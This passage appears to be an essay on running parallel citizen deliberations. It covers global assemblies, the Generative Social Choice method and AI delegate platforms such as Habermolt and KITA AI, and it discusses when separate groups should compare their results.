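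The groups had four minutes for each question of a standard intelligence test and got 80.5 per cent right. People who took the test alone averaged 45.7 per cent. The researchers also simulated subgroups by drawing individual tests at random and taking the most popular answer to each question. These simulated subgroups scored 64.1 per cent. But the researchers did not test subgroups that talked without the AI links, so the gain of 16 points over the simulated subgroups could come from ordinary conversation, from the exchange between subgroups or from both. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which has an interest in the result.

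In a puzzle, someone who spots the pattern can show it to the others, which helps the correct answer spread. A moral argument might spread because it is sound, or because it is vivid and easy to repeat. Rosenberg and colleagues write that strongly supported ideas spread faster through the network. This could also help an idea that was popular early on by chance, much like the songs in the music experiment.

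In an earlier trial, 80 people used the platform to discuss candidates in the 2024 American elections and settled on a favourite within six minutes. Because the subgroups were connected, the trial produced one result rather than a dozen or more independent ones. Another 80 people might have chosen someone else, and an organizer would have to run several unconnected networks to find out.

### Local meetings and a central assembly

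Some organizers connect groups through people and reports instead of software. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis had a core of 100 people drawn by lottery from around the world. Anyone else could hold a separate community assembly using the same learning materials, so these assemblies were not fully independent of the core. Little came of comparing their results. Claire Mellier, one of the initiators, says in International IDEA's *We need to reclaim the 'system-disrupting' power of deliberative democracy* that there was no infrastructure to make proper use of what the community assemblies produced.

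A second assembly, on food and climate, met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes 105 members who met in working groups based on their time zones for 14 three-hour sessions. According to *Global assemblies*, from the Global Citizens' Assembly, the organizers had systems for sharing perspectives across the groups, and the members produced 22 Calls to Action. Because the calls came from one connected process, they don't show whether groups in Asia and the Americas would have reached the same conclusions separately.

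The Global Citizens' Assembly later published reports comparing the 22 calls with insights from local assemblies and an analysis of more than 7,000 other participatory processes. Local groups that had already finished could not have copied the calls, so any agreement is more informative. However, analysts who already know the calls may notice agreement more readily than disagreement. They could reduce this problem by sorting the local results into themes before reading the calls.

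Campaigners want a similar arrangement for AI. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes "docking points", where international bodies would hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations around the world. In September 2026 the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. If all the assemblies used the toolkit, their results would be easier to compare, but the assemblies would also share whatever framing it contained.

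### When the results still differ

The simplest response is to publish all the results. In 2023 vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online consultation, reported agreement separately for each part of its deliberation on AI. At least 70 per cent of participants agreed with 307 of the 389 statements about global priorities, but only 2 of the 51 statements from a youth cohort reached that level. A combined figure of 309 out of 440 would have hidden the low agreement on the youth cohort's statements. But the two sets covered different subjects, so the young people may have raised harder questions rather than been more divided.

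AI can help when there is too much material to read. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes systems that sort thousands of contributions into themes while keeping minority positions visible, as in Engaged California's consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Language models have under-represented minority opinions when summarizing 1,000 people's views, so organizers should check the themes against a sample of the original contributions.

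A more selective approach is to publish a few statements that may contradict one another. An early version, in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), reduced the opinions of 100 people to five statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, set a limit on the total length instead, and each statement needs enough supporters to pay for its share:

supporters needed = number of people × length of statement ÷ total length allowed

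With 100 people and a limit of 200 words, a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes statements of different lengths that as many people as possible should strongly approve of.
2. It predicts, from what each person has written, who would approve of each one.
3. If a statement has enough supporters, it joins the list, and the people who paid for it drop out of the calculation.
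4. When no statement has enough support, the procedure accepts a weaker level of approval and tries again.

If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the method gives the majority's view nine-tenths of the space. Giving each view half would make a small minority look like half the public. With GPT-4o, the method outperformed four alternatives on drug reviews and on proposals for improving a city.

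Such a list doesn't show whether disagreement lies within parallel groups or between them. Ten groups that each split nine to one would produce the same list as nine unanimous groups and one that unanimously disagrees, so an organizer would need to publish each group's results as well.

Groups can also send delegates to a second round. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines one design in which regional panels meet first and then send delegates to a global summit. A second round lets people question one another's reasons, but it can distort the overall result. Suppose three groups of five favour a policy three votes to two, and two other groups of five oppose it unanimously. If each delegate votes with their group's majority, the policy wins three to two, although only 9 of the 25 people want it. Delegates should therefore bring their group's vote count and the minority's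 reasons as well as the group's verdict.

Experiments with AI delegates show two ways a second round can go wrong. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents had to divide time at an event between an East Asian performance and silence for South Asian prayers. One agent first proposed 30 minutes of performance and 10 of silence, and later 10 of performance and 20 of silence. But the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, with another agent only summarizing positions. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes AI delegates agreeing too readily. Its system also forces a decision when delegates can't agree, and the paper warns that this settles the matter by procedure, without real agreement.

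Bargaining lets groups act together while they still disagree. *The Dark Side of Morality* contrasts a "Discovery Model" of moral disputes, in which people try to find out who is right, with a "Negotiation Model", in which they try to settle the issue cooperatively. It gives tentative reasons for preferring negotiation, based on how each model might affect polarization. Opponents of assisted dying, for example, might accept a law limited to terminal illness in return for more palliative care funding and a review after five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse place their hopes in similar deals on a far larger scale.

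A deal does not show what either side believes, and its terms may depend on which side would lose less without one. Some people will refuse to trade because they think helping someone to die is wrong, whatever they are offered in return. Organizers should therefore record each group's verdict before bargaining starts, so that nobody mistakes the compromise for a shared moral view.

### AI representatives

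In some systems, AI agents do the comparing. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents one that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. A language model suggests who a policy would affect and gives each of them a value system, and AI agents then argue on their behalf. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that doesn't answer it concedes the point. A proposal counts as agreed only if no conflict over it remains. If conflict does remain, the system reports each position, the reasons for it and how well it meets several standards, such as the United Nations' development goals.

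A record of the disagreement is more useful to a policymaker than a forced consensus, because it shows what a decision would sacrifice. But the disagreement is between characters that a language model created. If the model leaves out a group of people at the start, no later step can restore their view. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say nobody should treat the results as a public consultation.

Simulated groups can also converge more or less than real people would. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human discussions with AI simulations of them. On a logic puzzle, the AI groups converged more than the people had. On the ethics of using AI in hiring, they stuck to their starting opinions more than people did. The ethics comparison covered only 20 people in five groups in a Japanese classroom, so the results don't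 show which error is typical.

*Habermolt* is a public platform where AI agents represent real people. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and can then join discussions without asking the user first. In each discussion, it writes an opinion, ranks the statements other agents have proposed and may propose one of its own. The platform recalculates the winning statement whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

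The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same words. Such opinions averaged 0.745 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of those. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747. If two communities sent such agents to separate deliberations, any agreement might reflect the language models more than the communities' own views.

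Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* raises the broader objection that assemblies also develop people's ability to take part in democratic life. Someone whose agent deliberates for them gets none of that practice and may never hear the argument that would have changed their mind.

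### How long to keep groups apart

One reason to wait before letting groups compare results is that an organizer can always introduce them later but can't make them forget what they have heard. The experiments on music and party politics suggest that early contact also gives more influence to whichever group reports first. Early contact could also hide that the same procedure leads separate groups to opposite verdicts.

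But isolation can leave a group without an argument it needs, and a like-minded group won't get the other side's arguments by deliberating longer on its own. Isolated groups can also agree for the wrong reason. Stein and colleagues point out that people with limited information may reach a consensus where full information would reveal a fundamental conflict. Groups may also be reluctant to change a recommendation they have already published, so contact after that point may achieve little.

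Much of this conflict disappears if groups share their arguments before their verdicts. Members would first record their ratings and reasons privately. The organizer would then give every group a list of all the groups' arguments, without saying how many people supported each one. Members would rate the policy again before learning what the other groups concluded. This would correct omissions early and limit the pressure to follow a majority, but the groups would no longer be fully independent because they would all read the same list.

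An organizer with 40 groups could also keep ten randomly chosen groups isolated until the end. If the 30 connected groups ended with more similar ratings than the isolated ten, contact would be the likely cause. The arguments members gave for changing their ratings would then help show whether they had learned something or merely followed the rest.

The best time for groups to compare results also depends on the question. Most people have already heard the main arguments about assisted dying, so groups discussing it would lose little independence by comparing results early. On a newer question, such as whether chatbots should be available for romance, the first argument to circulate could shape every group's view, which is a good reason to keep the groups apart for longer.
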